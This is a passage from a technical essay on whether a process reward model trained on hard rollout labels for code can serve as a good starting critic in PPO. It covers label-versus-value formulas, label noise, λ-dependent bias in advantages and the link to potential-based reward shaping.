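The PRM's labels come from four policies that had already had some PPO training, while a new run starts again from the supervised model. That model may be less able to finish the same prefixes, so labels that were accurate for the four policies could be too high for it at first. PPO's updates to the critic should correct the mismatch, but they could also overwrite the PRM's useful knowledge about individual lines. Comparing the critic's predictions with fresh rollouts at several points in the run would show how much of that knowledge the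 critic keeps.

Even a critic that keeps everything the PRM learned may not help the policy much, because an ordinary critic might learn the same things within a few updates. The effect also depends on λ. With λ at 1, a better critic would only reduce noise, while with a lower λ, its ability to recognise a line with a fatal error could also change which tokens are penalised.

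## What does a hard rollout label measure, and how far is it from a value?

Dai and colleagues describe their way of labelling lines as a "hard" value estimation to explain why a PRM might make a good starting critic. A value is the chance that the current policy turns a prefix into a passing program in one attempt, whereas their label is positive if any of 20 attempts passes. Both are low for a hopeless prefix, but they can differ widely for other prefixes.

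### From success rate to label

Suppose a policy completes a prefix correctly with probability v. One rollout fails with probability 1 − v, and K independent rollouts all fail with probability (1 − v)^K. The hard label is positive unless that happens, so

```
P(positive label) = 1 − (1 − v)^K
```

*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) uses the same relation to calculate how many attempts a model needs at a problem. By its formula, a prefix with v = 0.05 needs 59 rollouts for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, and one with v = 0.01 needs 299.

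The PRM's training data contain only the labels, not v. The prediction that minimises squared error is the average label. Since the label is +1 with probability P and −1 otherwise, a well-trained PRM's score tends to

```
P − (1 − P) = 2[1 − (1 − v)^K] − 1
```

Dai's team also tried cross-entropy loss and got worse results. Using it would not have changed the target, because the best prediction under cross-entropy is also the average label.

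| Success rate v | Chance of a positive label, K = 8 | Chance of a positive label, K = 20 | PRM score, K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.18 | −0.64 |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.50 | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |

With 20 rollouts, almost all the variation in the score is among prefixes that succeed less than a fifth of the time.

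For example, suppose a model has a 90 per cent chance of finishing a program correctly. It then writes a line that commits it to tracking list positions by hand, which it usually gets wrong, and its chance falls to 20 per cent. The value drops by 0.7, but the chance of a positive label drops only from almost exactly 1 to 0.988, a change about 60 times smaller. If the program fails, this line is probably the reason, but its label will almost certainly be +1.

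When v is close to zero, hard labels instead magnify differences between prefixes. A line that lowers v by only 0.09, from 0.10 to 0.01, lowers the chance of a positive label by 0.70. The slope of the curve, K(1 − v)^(K−1), is 20 at v = 0, 1 at about v = 0.15, and 0.00004 at v = 0.5, so hard labels hide differences between good prefixes.

We could recover v from P using v = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/K), but this needs an extremely accurate PRM. With K = 20, P = 0.99 corresponds to v = 0.21, P = 0.999 to 0.29 and P = 0.9999 to 0.37.

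With K = 1, the formula gives P = v, so a single rollout is a noisy label that equals the value on average, like the returns that critics normally learn from. Extra rollouts make a soft label more precise, but they move a hard label's average further from the value.

The formula applies exactly to a prefix chosen in advance for testing. Binary search tests only a few lines in each program and uses those results to label the others.

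### The best of 20 attempts

The quantity 1 − (1 − v)^K is the value of a different policy, one that writes K completions of the prefix, runs the tests on each, and keeps one that passes if any does. Dai and colleagues intended something like this, since they describe the 20 rollouts as approximating an oracle that can complete partial code. The policy in PPO gets only one attempt per sampled program, and its critic has to predict the result of that attempt.

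The optimistic label might suit the policy better later in training. If reinforcement learning trains the policy to do in one attempt what used to take it 20, v rises towards the old best-of-20 figure. But the critic must be accurate for the current policy throughout training, including at the start.

As K grows, the chance of a positive label approaches 1 for every prefix with v above 0, so in the limit the label depends only on whether success is possible. A language model has some chance of success from almost every prefix. Even after the faulty line 4 of `has_negative`, it could define the function again underneath, and Python would use the second definition. If it does this correctly once in 1,000 attempts, 20 rollouts have a 2 per cent chance of including a success, while 10,000 almost certainly include one.

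Line 4 therefore gets a negative label only because K is small. Positive and negative labels are equally likely at v = 0.034 with 20 rollouts and at v = 0.083 with eight. In practice, a negative label means the policy rarely succeeds from that prefix, and the threshold for "rarely" depends on the number of rollouts.

### Reachability never rises, but a value can

If success becomes unreachable as the model writes, it stays unreachable, so there is at most one boundary for binary search to find.

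Values follow a different rule. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection*, write it as follows for a task whose only reward comes at the end:

```
V(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) · V(s′)
```

Here a is a possible next step, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes it, and s′ is the prefix with that step added. The value before a step is the average of the values after each possible step, weighted by that step's probability. The values along an output therefore form a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value always equals its present value. They can still rise or fall within any single output.

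In the `has_negative` example, the value is 0.5 after line 1, 0.6 after line 2, 0.7 after line 3 and 0 after line 4. Since line 2 raises the value, some other possible second line must lower it. If we treat line 4 as fatal, reachability is 1 after each of the first three lines and 0 after line 4. It identifies the same bad line but gives lines 2 and 3 no credit for making success more likely.

Best-of-20 success follows neither rule exactly. It can rise, because a line that raises v from 0.01 to 0.10 increases the chance of a positive label from 0.18 to 0.88. The assumption behind binary search is therefore only approximately true for a finite number of rollouts.

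On average, though, best-of-20 success falls as the policy writes. Suppose a prefix has v = 0.10, and the next line is equally likely to raise v to 0.20 or lower it to 0. The average value stays at 0.10, but the chance of a positive label falls from 0.88 to an average of 0.49, because it becomes either 0.99 or 0. The 20 rollouts from the earlier prefix can include both lines, while the 20 from the later prefix all continue from the line the policy wrote. The predictions of a critic that reproduced the hard labels perfectly would therefore tend to fall over the course of an output, even when the policy was doing no worse than usual.

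### Mistakes that the policy can repair

A step can be wrong without lowering the value much. For example, a program might start a counter at 1 instead of 0 but subtract 1 before returning it. Reasoning models also often write a wrong step and then backtrack. If a policy repairs a mistake and succeeds in eight out of ten rollouts, the value after the mistake is 0.8.

Researchers who want a PRM to find errors treat this as noise in the labels. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared hard labels with human judgements of the same steps in PRM800K. With rollouts from seven models, the labels matched the human judgements for only 61 to 67 per cent of steps. Some wrong steps had positive labels because the model later corrected itself, and some correct steps had negative labels because it made mistakes afterwards.

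As a first remedy, Xie and colleagues had a language model look for rollouts that explicitly corrected the step in question, and counted those rollouts as failures. This raised the PRM's score on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a mathematics solution, from 30.4 to 44.3. Repeatedly replacing labels that differed strongly from the PRM's predictions raised the score to 57.4. They did not test the resulting PRM in reinforcement learning.

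The first remedy would make the labels worse for a critic. If all eight successful rollouts in the example above explicitly correct the mistake, the new label is 0, even though the policy's chance of success is still 0.8. Xie and colleagues argue that the correctness of a step should not depend on which policy continues from it, but a critic's value has to depend on the policy because it measures that policy's expected success.

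*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared rollout labels with human judgements on 3,400 annotated solutions, using eight rollouts per step. When the labels put the first error too early, the question was usually one that the rollout model seldom solved. When a strong Qwen model's labels put it too late, the question was usually one the model could solve, which suggests that the model had been correcting the error in its rollouts. Ding and colleagues conclude that a PRM trained on such labels estimates only the rollout model's potential to reach the right answer. This is exactly the estimate a critic needs, as long as the rollout model is the current policy.

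Some disagreements are real errors. Xie and colleagues give an example in which a solution has to add the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. The solution wrongly treats 481 (13 × 37) as prime and finishes with the wrong answer, 484. A PRM trained on hard labels scores the finished answer 58.9 out of 100. The correct value is 0, because no policy can change an answer that is already complete.

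### Which labels make better PRMs?

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compares hard and soft labels. The team sampled six to eight solutions to each of about 500,000 problems and ran eight rollouts from every step. They then trained one PRM on hard labels and another on soft labels, in both cases leaving out all steps after the first one with no successful rollout.

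In the best-of-8 test, the PRM chose one of eight solutions to each problem, and its score was the average accuracy of its choices across seven benchmarks. The second test, ProcessBench, used an F1 score that combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones.

| Training labels | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rollout labels | 65.5 | 40.2 |
| Soft rollout labels | 64.4 | 40.2 |
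| Human labels (PRM800K) | 64.9 | 56.5 |

A majority vote among the eight solutions scored 66.2, and none of the three beat it. The two kinds of rollout label were about equally good, and both were much worse than human labels at finding errors.

Zhang and colleagues then filtered a set of 3 million samples. They used a 72-billion-parameter language model to judge each step, and kept the 1.5 million samples in which the model's judgments and the rollout labels located the first error at the same step. Hard and soft labels again performed about equally before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better on both tests afterward. The team also raised the share of rollouts that had to succeed for a positive label from one in eight to seven in eight. Performance got worse as the threshold rose, so they recommend calling a step correct if any rollout succeeds.

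They attribute these results to mixing two aims. A PRM should judge whether each step is correct, but training on rollouts also teaches it to predict success, which is what a value model is for. A correct step can then get a soft label below 1, which makes it harder for the PRM to separate correct steps from wrong ones. They add that eight rollouts give only a crude estimate of the success rate.

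This is a good argument against using soft labels to find errors, but the same reasoning favours them for a critic. The table shows four prefixes with invented success rates and the hard label (1 or 0) that 20 rollouts would most likely produce for each.

| Last step in the prefix | Is the step correct? | Hard label | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step, easy problem | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Correct step, hard problem | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
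| Mistake that the policy usually repairs | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Mistake that the policy cannot repair | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column gives the average soft label. An error-finder should treat the first two prefixes alike, and hard labels help by hiding the difficulty of the problem. A critic should predict very different values for them, because success is much less likely on the hard problem. The table may also explain why a higher threshold hurt the Qwen team's PRMs. If a step needed seven successes out of eight, the correct step on the hard problem would usually be labelled wrong.

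The filtering also favours hard labels. When the judge and the rollouts agree on the first error, the hard labels up to that point match the judge's labels. The comparison after filtering is therefore between judgements of correctness and success rates, on tests that mostly reward judging correctness. It does not show that hard labels estimate success rates better.

Other results in the same paper suggest that rollout labels do teach a PRM something about future success. A PRM trained on 860,000 samples with hard rollout labels scored 65.9 in the best-of-8 test, and one trained on the judge's labels for the same solutions scored 65.3. On ProcessBench, the PRM trained on rollout labels scored 40.1 and the other scored 46.5. Zhang and colleagues consider the best-of-8 scores inflated, because a PRM can earn them by accepting right answers that rest on flawed reasoning. But if the reward depends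 only on the final answer, a critic should accept those solutions too.

They also found that the best way to score a whole solution depended on the labels. The last step's score worked better than the product or minimum of all the step scores for PRMs trained on rollouts, but worse for PRMs trained on human or judge labels. We would expect this if the rollout-trained models behave like value functions. The latest value already takes the earlier steps into account, so multiplying all the values counts the same evidence several times.

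In *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025), Chen, He and colleagues separated the two aims by giving one network two outputs. One is trained to predict whether each step is correct, using labels from the language model DeepSeek-V3, and the other is trained to predict the chance of future success. For the second output, soft labels did slightly better than hard ones. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model chose among 512 solutions to each MATH problem, accuracy was 63.4 per cent with soft labels, 62.8 with hard labels and 61.1 when the final result was copied to every step. On Gaokao2023, a set of Chinese exam problems, the figures were 50.4, 49.7 and 49.4 in the same order.

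These differences are small, and they were even smaller for a Llama model. Choosing among finished solutions is also an easy test of values. Park and colleagues point out that any transformation that preserves the order of the success probabilities leaves the ranking unchanged. The hard-label formula preserves that order, so a PRM that learned it perfectly would choose the same solutions as a perfect value function. In PPO, the critic's predictions must also be the right size, because advantages depend on the differences between predictions and between predictions and returns.

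### Labels between hard and soft

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, tried to keep the hard label's focus on errors without ignoring large drops in the success rate. They divided the success rate after a step by the success rate before it, and labelled the step positive if the ratio was at least 0.8. A step that takes v from 0.9 to 0.2 has a ratio of 0.22, so it is labelled negative. They ran 32 to 128 rollouts per step, with more for harder problems.

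This raised the average ProcessBench score from 73.2 with hard labels to 75.2. Raising the required ratio to 1, so that any step that lowered the estimated success rate was labelled bad, reduced the score to 72.3. Estimates from a limited number of rollouts often fall slightly after a good step, so this rule labels many good steps as bad.

Ding and colleagues use soft labels for the steps just before the first error and hard labels elsewhere. Applying soft labels to the last two steps before the error worked better than using only hard or only soft labels. They also divide each soft label by the rollout model's overall success rate on the question and cap the result at 1. For example, a step with a 20 per cent success rate on a question the model solves 40 per cent of the time gets a label of 0.5. Dividing this way helps when labels come from models of different strengths, but it removes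 the information about difficulty that a critic needs.

Both methods improve error detection, but neither produces a value. Zhao's ratio is close to an advantage because it compares the chance of success before and after a step, but the final label records only whether the ratio passed a threshold. A critic initialised from either kind of PRM would still have to learn how likely each prefix is to succeed.

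### How noisy are rollout labels?

Soft labels are right on average, but each one rests on a limited number of rollouts. Sun and colleagues treat the result as a single draw from a binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in K independent attempts. The label can take only K + 1 different values, and its standard deviation is

```
√( v(1 − v) / K )
```

With eight rollouts, the standard error of a soft label is about 0.18 at v = 0.5 and 0.11 at v = 0.9. With 20, it falls to 0.11 at v = 0.5. A hard label from 20 rollouts, by contrast, has almost no noise at v = 0.5, but it also gives almost no information about the value there. It is noisiest near v = 0.034, where it is equally likely to be positive or negative.

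Several methods use the success count to account for this uncertainty. Sun and colleagues have the model predict a distribution over the possible counts instead of a single number, which improved results by about one to two points. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) trains a PRM to predict both a success rate and how certain that rate is. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) finds, in a theoretical analysis, that positive labels are least reliable when few of their rollouts succeeded. This difference is lost in a hard label, because 1 success in 20 and 20 in 20 both give +1. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) keeps the success fractions as training targets for about 200,000 solutions.

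More rollouts reduce the noise in soft labels, but they do not make a PRM's scores accurate for a different policy. Park and colleagues ran new rollouts from many prefixes and compared the success rates with the scores of two published PRMs, one from the Qwen team and one from Math-Shepherd. The scores were often too high, especially for weaker policies and harder problems. In some cases, the score was close to 1 even though the policy almost never succeeded.

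Park and colleagues point out that a PRM's input does not identify the model that will finish the solution, although the chance of success depends on it. Hard labels probably also inflate the scores, since both PRMs were trained on them. With eight rollouts, even a PRM that predicted hard labels perfectly would give 0.83 to a prefix that succeeds 20 per cent of the time.

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error into two parts:

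```
score − V_now = (score − V_label) + (V_label − V_now)
```

V_label is the value under the policy that generated the rollouts, and V_now is the value under the current policy. The gap between the PRM's output and V_now has two parts. The difference between the output and V_label comes from imperfect training of the PRM, and the difference between V_label and V_now comes from the change of policy.

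They measured both parts on mathematics problems with images, using a PRM trained on success fractions. When the rollouts came from the same policy as the labels and the problems resembled the training data, the errors were centred on zero. The errors were much larger on held-out geometry problems. When a weaker, 2-billion-parameter model wrote the rollouts, the scores were too high on average, even on familiar kinds of problem. Soft labels can therefore teach a PRM fairly accurate values for one policy, but those values do not carry over to a weaker one.

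The same problem affects the code labels. Suppose the four checkpoints that produced them complete a prefix 5, 10, 15 and 20 per cent of the time, and the supervised model, from which the new run starts, completes it 2 per cent of the time. If each checkpoint supplies the same number of labels, the average chance of a positive label is 0.87, but the new critic should start at 0.02. If the supervised model wrote all 20 rollouts, the chance would still be 0.33. Most of the gap in this example therefore comes from the stronger checkpoints, and the rest comes from the hard labels.

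### Scale, comments and line ends

The other mismatches between the code labels and values are easier to fix. Because the labels run from −1 to +1, an accurate PRM's raw score is too low as a value for prefixes with v below about 0.036, and too high for almost all others. Adding 1 to the score and halving it gives the chance of a positive label. A prefix with v = 0 then correctly gets 0, but one with v = 0.2 still gets 0.99.

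The neutral label for comments becomes 0.5 after this conversion, so a comment would raise the prediction for a broken program and lower it for a promising one. Giving each comment the same label as the code before it would avoid this in a critic, but would bring back the reward for padding that the neutral label was meant to reduce. A PRM used as both a reward and a starting critic would need different labels for each use.

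The labels also leave out the tokens within a line. Halfway through `return min(xs)`, for instance, the policy may still have several good ways to finish the line. Value pretraining could teach the critic what to predict at these tokens.

Correcting the scale and the comments would still leave the flat part of the curve, where v = 0.2 and v = 0.9 get almost the same label. Soft labels would remove it, but they require more sampling, because the labelling algorithm stops sampling from a prefix as soon as one completion passes and so never counts how many of the 20 would have succeeded. The algorithm could instead record how many attempts the first success took, which is about one on average at v = 0.9 and about five at v = 0.2. Recording only whether the first attempt passed would also work, giving a label that equals the value on average with no extra sampling.

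## What can a better initial critic change in training?

The effect of a critic's starting point depends mainly on λ. At λ = 1, a poor initial critic makes the policy gradient noisier but doesn't change its average direction. When λ is below 1, it can also make that average direction wrong. In both cases, the critic's initial error shrinks as it learns from new returns, but the policy may already have changed by then.

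### At λ = 1, the critic affects only the noise

Let V(s) be the true value of a prefix under the current policy, and suppose the critic outputs V(s) + e(s), where e is its error. At λ = 1 the estimated advantage is

```
Â_t = G_t − V(s_t) − e(s_t)
```

The critic's error depends on the prefix, not on the next token, so it acts as part of the baseline and cancels out of the average gradient. A critic copied from a PRM therefore gives the same average gradient as a random critic or a perfect one. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses this to argue for critics over process rewards, because an imperfect value estimate leaves the expected objective unchanged and gives the policy nothing to exploit. For PPO, the argument is exact only at λ = 1 and before clipping starts. Clipping depends on the sign of the advantage, so an error large enough to flip that sign also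 changes which updates PPO clips.

The critic must also not have been fitted to the returns in the same batch. Schulman and colleagues update the policy using the critic from before its own update. They point out that a critic that had overfitted the batch could make every temporal-difference error zero, and the policy would then learn nothing. The first policy update therefore uses the copied critic unchanged, unless value pretraining comes first.

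The noise depends on the size of the advantages. If a prefix has value v and the return is 1 or 0, the mean squared advantage is

```
E[Â²] = v(1 − v) + e²
```

The first term comes from the uncertainty of the outcome, which no critic can remove, and the second comes from the critic's error. The table gives the total for several critics, assuming that the PRM has learned the average hard label for 20 rollouts perfectly. Rescaling means adding 1 to the PRM's score and halving the result.

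| Value v | Correct critic | Critic that always outputs 0.5 | Raw PRM score | Rescaled PRM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A correct critic helps most where the outcome is already almost certain. For example, it gives every token after a fatal error an advantage of 0, so those tokens stop adding noise. A rescaled PRM does this too, and also does well on prefixes that nearly always succeed. For prefixes in between, it is worse than a constant, because training on hard labels pushes all their scores close to 1. Whether a PRM reduces noise at the start of training therefore depends on how many of the policy's prefixes are almost certain to fail or to pass.

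A baseline can change which policy training reaches, as well as how noisy the updates are, because training takes a limited number of steps of limited size. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) compared baselines that gave equally noisy updates, on a single choice among three options with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. They calculated the baseline that minimises variance, then added or subtracted 0.5, which raises the variance equally. With the lower baseline, the policy quickly settled on one option, which in some runs was the one worth 0.7. With the higher baseline, learning was slower, but all 15 runs ended at the best option.

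A low baseline makes most advantages positive, so training makes the policy more likely to repeat whatever it happened to sample. When Chung and colleagues tested a choice between rewards of 1 and 0 with the baseline fixed at −1, between 5 and 22 per cent of runs got stuck on the wrong option, depending on the step size. These runs used the natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each step. Chung and colleagues prove that the ordinary gradient converges in the two-option task, but they saw similar tendencies with it in other experiments. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) also suggests that limiting how strongly the policy commits to what it has sampled may be a more important benefit of baselines than lower variance.

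With a raw PRM score as the baseline, the average advantage of a sampled token at λ = 1 is v minus the score. This difference is +1 at v = 0 and about −0.78 at v = 0.2. In its first updates, the policy would therefore tend to become more likely to repeat what it wrote after a fatal error and less likely to repeat what it wrote while the program could still pass. These effects cancel over many samples of the same prefix, but most prefixes appear only once.

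### Below λ = 1, critic errors bias the update

Writing V̂ for the critic's output and R for the final reward, we can expand generalised advantage estimation for a token with n tokens left, including itself:

```
Â_t = (1 − λ) [ V̂(s_{t+1}) + λV̂(s_{t+2}) + … + λ^{n−2} V̂(s_{t+n−1}) ]
      + λ^{n−1} R − V̂(s_t)
```

The last term is still a baseline that does not bias the policy gradient. Errors in the bracketed terms do not cancel, because those terms evaluate later prefixes, which depend on the token the policy chose.

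In a long output, these terms have most of the weight. The programs in Dai and colleagues' Qwen2.5 training data average about 170 tokens. With λ at 0.95, the test result would have a weight of about 0.0002 in the advantage of the first token of such a program, and the rest would come from the critic. Dai and colleagues list other PPO settings for this model but not λ, so we cannot tell how strongly the starting critic influenced their early updates.

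Suppose the policy is equally likely to write either of two next lines, one leading to a value of 0.7 and the other to 0.2. The value before the line is their average, 0.45. The table treats each line as one action and compares a correct critic with a rescaled PRM that has learned hard labels perfectly.

| Critic | Average advantage of the better line | Average advantage of the worse line | Difference |
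|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, any λ | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| Hard-label PRM, λ = 1 | −0.30 | −0.80 | 0.50 |
| Hard-label PRM, λ = 0 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.01 |

At λ = 1, the PRM lowers both advantages but preserves the difference between them, which is what the policy learns from. At λ = 0, the difference almost disappears, and the policy hardly learns to prefer the better line. More samples would not help. Schulman and colleagues regard bias as worse than variance because a biased gradient can lead to a solution that is not even a local optimum, even with unlimited data.

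If the critic is wrong by the same amount c for every prefix, the effect is narrower. The terms in brackets then add c(1 − λ^{n−1}), which depends only on how many tokens remain. When c is negative, this favours ending the output sooner, as in the length collapse described earlier.

In Schulman and colleagues' robot experiments, where the critic learned from scratch, λ = 0 gave too much bias, and the best settings were usually between 0.9 and 0.99. An accurate initial critic could make lower settings usable from the start, where the critic's estimates determine which line gets the blame.

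### A failed program scored on the wrong scale

The password program from Dai and colleagues' appendix shows what the mismatch in scale could do. The PRM's score drops from 0.93 to −0.69 after one line, and is −0.66, −0.62, −0.78 and −0.74 after the next four. Suppose a new PPO run uses these scores as its first value estimates. We treat each line as one action and ending the output as the last action, and leave out the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The program fails, so its return is 0 under the paper's reward.

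| Action | Score before | Score after | Return 0, λ = 0 | Return 0, λ = 1 | Return −1, λ = 0 | Return −1, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `if not any(...)` | 0.93 | −0.69 | −1.62 | −0.93 | −1.62 | −1.93 |
| `password = chr(...)` | −0.69 | −0.66 | +0.03 | +0.69 | +0.03 | −0.31 |
| `if password > "z":` | −0.66 | −0.62 | +0.04 | +0.66 | +0.04 | −0.34 |
| `password = "a"` | −0.62 | −0.78 | −0.16 | +0.62 | −0.16 | −0.38 |
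| `print(...)` | −0.78 | −0.74 | +0.04 | +0.78 | +0.04 | −0.22 |
| End the output | −0.74 | none | +0.74 | +0.74 | −0.26 | −0.26 |

Each λ = 0 entry is the score after the action minus the score before it, except in the last row, where the return replaces the score after the action. Each λ = 1 entry is the return minus the score before the action.

With a return of 0 and λ = 1, every action after the drop gets a large positive advantage, even though the program fails. The PRM scores a hopeless program at −1, so a return of 0 is higher than the predicted value. In a program that passes, a line written at a score of 0.93 would get an advantage of only +0.07, about a tenth of what the lines after the error get. Over many samples the effects of these large advantages cancel, because any other line written from the same broken prefix would get much the same advantage, but a single sample reinforces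 whichever line the policy happened to write.

At λ = 0, the line where the score drops is still penalised, and the false bonus applies only to ending the output. This bonus does not cancel, because continuing the program receives about 0 while stopping receives +0.74. The policy would learn to stop after a mistake, even when it might still have repaired the program. At λ = 0.95, the bonus also reaches earlier tokens, halving about every 13 or 14 tokens, slightly more than one line in the Qwen2.5 data.

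Setting the failing return to −1 matches the PRM's scale and removes the false bonuses. Keeping the return at 0 and rescaling the PRM's scores works equally well, and the advantages are then exactly half those in the last two columns. All these advantages are calculated for the first batch, and Dai and colleagues did not report any. The critic would begin to correct its scale with its first update.

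*Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar effect in simulated robot tasks, for agents that learn from a fixed dataset before acting for themselves. One standard method, conservative Q-learning, is designed to underestimate the values of unfamiliar actions. When the agent starts to act, poor actions earn more than these low estimates, so they look like improvements, and the agent's success rate falls. In the paper's experiment, the success rate recovered over the same period that the value estimates moved to the right scale.

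Nakamoto and colleagues call a value function calibrated with respect to a reference policy μ if

```
average over a ~ π of Q̂(s, a)  ≥  V^μ(s)     for every state s in the data
```

where Q̂ is the learned estimate and π is the policy being trained. In other words, the estimates must not fall below what some weaker policy would really achieve. Their method enforces this during pretraining and beat the best earlier methods on 9 of 11 tasks.

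When returns are 0 or 1, no policy has a value below 0, so a raw PRM score of −0.69 fails the test for every possible reference policy. Rescaling the scores fixes this. Nakamoto and colleagues also want the estimates to stay below the trained policy's true value. A hard-label PRM violates this even after rescaling, because it gives 0.99 to a prefix with a value of 0.2. The comparison with PPO is only an analogy, because Q-learning chooses actions by comparing their estimated values, while PPO's critic scores prefixes. The critic's errors therefore distort policy updates only through noise or, when λ < 1, through its estimates for later prefixes.

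### What fades and what can last

The critic's initial outputs should fade. Suppose the policy stays fixed and the critic keeps a separate number for each prefix, moving it a fraction α of the way towards every return it observes. Since the average return is the true value, the expected error after k updates is

```
e_k = (1 − α)^k · e_0
```

When α is 0.1, 12 per cent of the starting error remains after 20 updates and 0.5 per cent after 50. This assumes the critic learns from full returns, as in VC-PPO.

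A neural critic is rarely trained on the same prefix twice, so it has to correct its errors by generalising. An error shared by all prefixes should disappear first, because every token pushes the critic in the same direction. An error about one kind of line shrinks only when such lines appear in training. A critic initialised from a PRM should therefore correct an inherited error in scale sooner than it loses what the PRM learned about particular mistakes, whether that is right or wrong.

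Features that the critic inherits from the PRM can persist after training has changed its initial outputs. If the PRM has learned to represent whether a loop returns too early, for example, the critic may need only a few episodes to learn how that feature should affect its value estimate. A critic copied from the supervised model might have to learn the feature itself from whole-program results.

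An experiment by Shan and colleagues gives some idea of how much a better initial critic could help. They froze Qwen3-8B-Base as the policy and trained critics of 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters to predict its returns on mathematics problems, using ten random seeds for each size. They compared the predictions with success rates from fresh rollouts. Larger critics were hardly more accurate, and at every size the final error varied sharply with the seed.

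The variation between seeds suggests that chance differences in initialisation or data order can have a lasting effect on a critic, even when training appears to have converged, so a better start could also have a lasting effect. However, Shan and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement with size to the critic's design, because it must produce a value in one pass, without intermediate reasoning. If they are right, starting from a PRM with the same design could help the critic reach that limit sooner but not pass it. They did not test this, since all their critics started from base language models.

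The effect on the policy may last longest. With PPO's usual clipping, a token that gets a false bonus in every batch can become roughly 20 per cent more likely with each batch, and about six times as likely after ten, if the penalty for drifting does not prevent this. The critic may be accurate by then, but the policy now writes different programs. Chung and colleagues describe a vicious cycle in which bad updates produce a worse policy, whose samples lead to more bad updates.

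Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, use "unlearning" for a performance drop at the start of fine-tuning that the agent may recover from, and "forgetting" for one that is nearly impossible to recover from. In a simulated kitchen task, they fine-tuned agents pretrained on a fixed dataset, using only new experience. With two standard methods, success fell to nearly 0 per cent and did not recover. The value functions entered a "downward spiral", in which pessimistic estimates for unfamiliar actions became targets for other estimates. By the time the values recovered, the policy had lost what it had learned.

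To fix this, they froze the pretrained policy and collected 5,000 steps of new experience with it before training either the policy or the value function. Their agents then learned faster and scored higher than agents trained with existing methods. Value pretraining protects a language model's critic in a similar way. Training the critic on full returns also breaks the spiral directly, because its targets no longer include its own predictions.

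Wang, Lin and Zhang (2023), in *Warm-Start Actor-Critic*, analyse training that begins from an already capable policy. In each round, errors in the critic and in the policy update make the new policy's value differ from that of an ideal update. Later rounds carry these errors forward and can amplify them. The paper proves that if the errors have a non-negligible bias, a gap to the best policy remains however good the initial policy is. The theorem concerns a warm-started policy, not a warm-started critic, but for PPO with λ < 1 it still suggests that the critic's accuracy throughout training matters more than its accuracy in the first batch.

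### Starting values and shaping rewards

An older line of work connects initial values with reward shaping, which adds rewards to guide a learner. Careless shaping can teach the wrong behaviour. Lecture slides by Klassen (2016) describe an agent that was rewarded for riding a simulated bicycle towards its goal but not penalised for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

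Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. It gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward for moving from s to s′:

```
F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)
```

Riding in a circle now earns no extra reward, because the bicycle loses on the way back what it gained on the way out. Ng and colleagues prove that adding F leaves the optimal policies unchanged for any Φ, and that no other form of extra reward guarantees this unless we know more about the task.

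Now let Φ be a PRM's score, with γ = 1. The shaped return from a prefix is

```
G′_t = Σ_{k ≥ t} [ r_k + Φ(s_{k+1}) − Φ(s_k) ]
     = G_t + Φ(end) − Φ(s_t)
     = G_t − Φ(s_t)
```

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and only the first and last potentials remain. The last step requires the potential of a finished output to be 0, a condition that *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) attributes to work by Grześ in 2017. If the finished password program kept its PRM score of −0.74 as its potential, the policy's total reward would include that score, as if the PRM were an outcome reward model.

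The result, G_t − Φ(s_t), is the advantage that PPO computes at λ = 1 when its critic outputs Φ. Shaping the reward with a PRM is therefore equivalent here to using the PRM as a baseline. For example, the line where the password program's score drops gets 0 − 0.93 = −0.93 either way.

For the first batch, we can extend this to any λ if the shaped run also has a critic. Call that critic V′. Its temporal-difference error is

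```
r + Φ(s′) − Φ(s) + V′(s′) − V′(s)
```

which is also the error of a critic V′ + Φ without shaping. A shaped run whose critic starts at 0 therefore has the same first advantages as an unshaped run whose critic starts from the PRM. Doing both would subtract the PRM's score twice. An engineer who shapes the reward with changes in a good PRM's score should start the critic near 0 and not copy the PRM.

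Schulman and colleagues interpret generalised advantage estimation as reward shaping with the critic as the potential, followed by a steeper discount of γλ. With a correct critic, an action's whole effect on the expected reward appears immediately as a change in value. Later terms then add only noise, so a lower λ can reduce their weight without adding bias. A PRM that approximates values would provide some of this benefit from the first batch.

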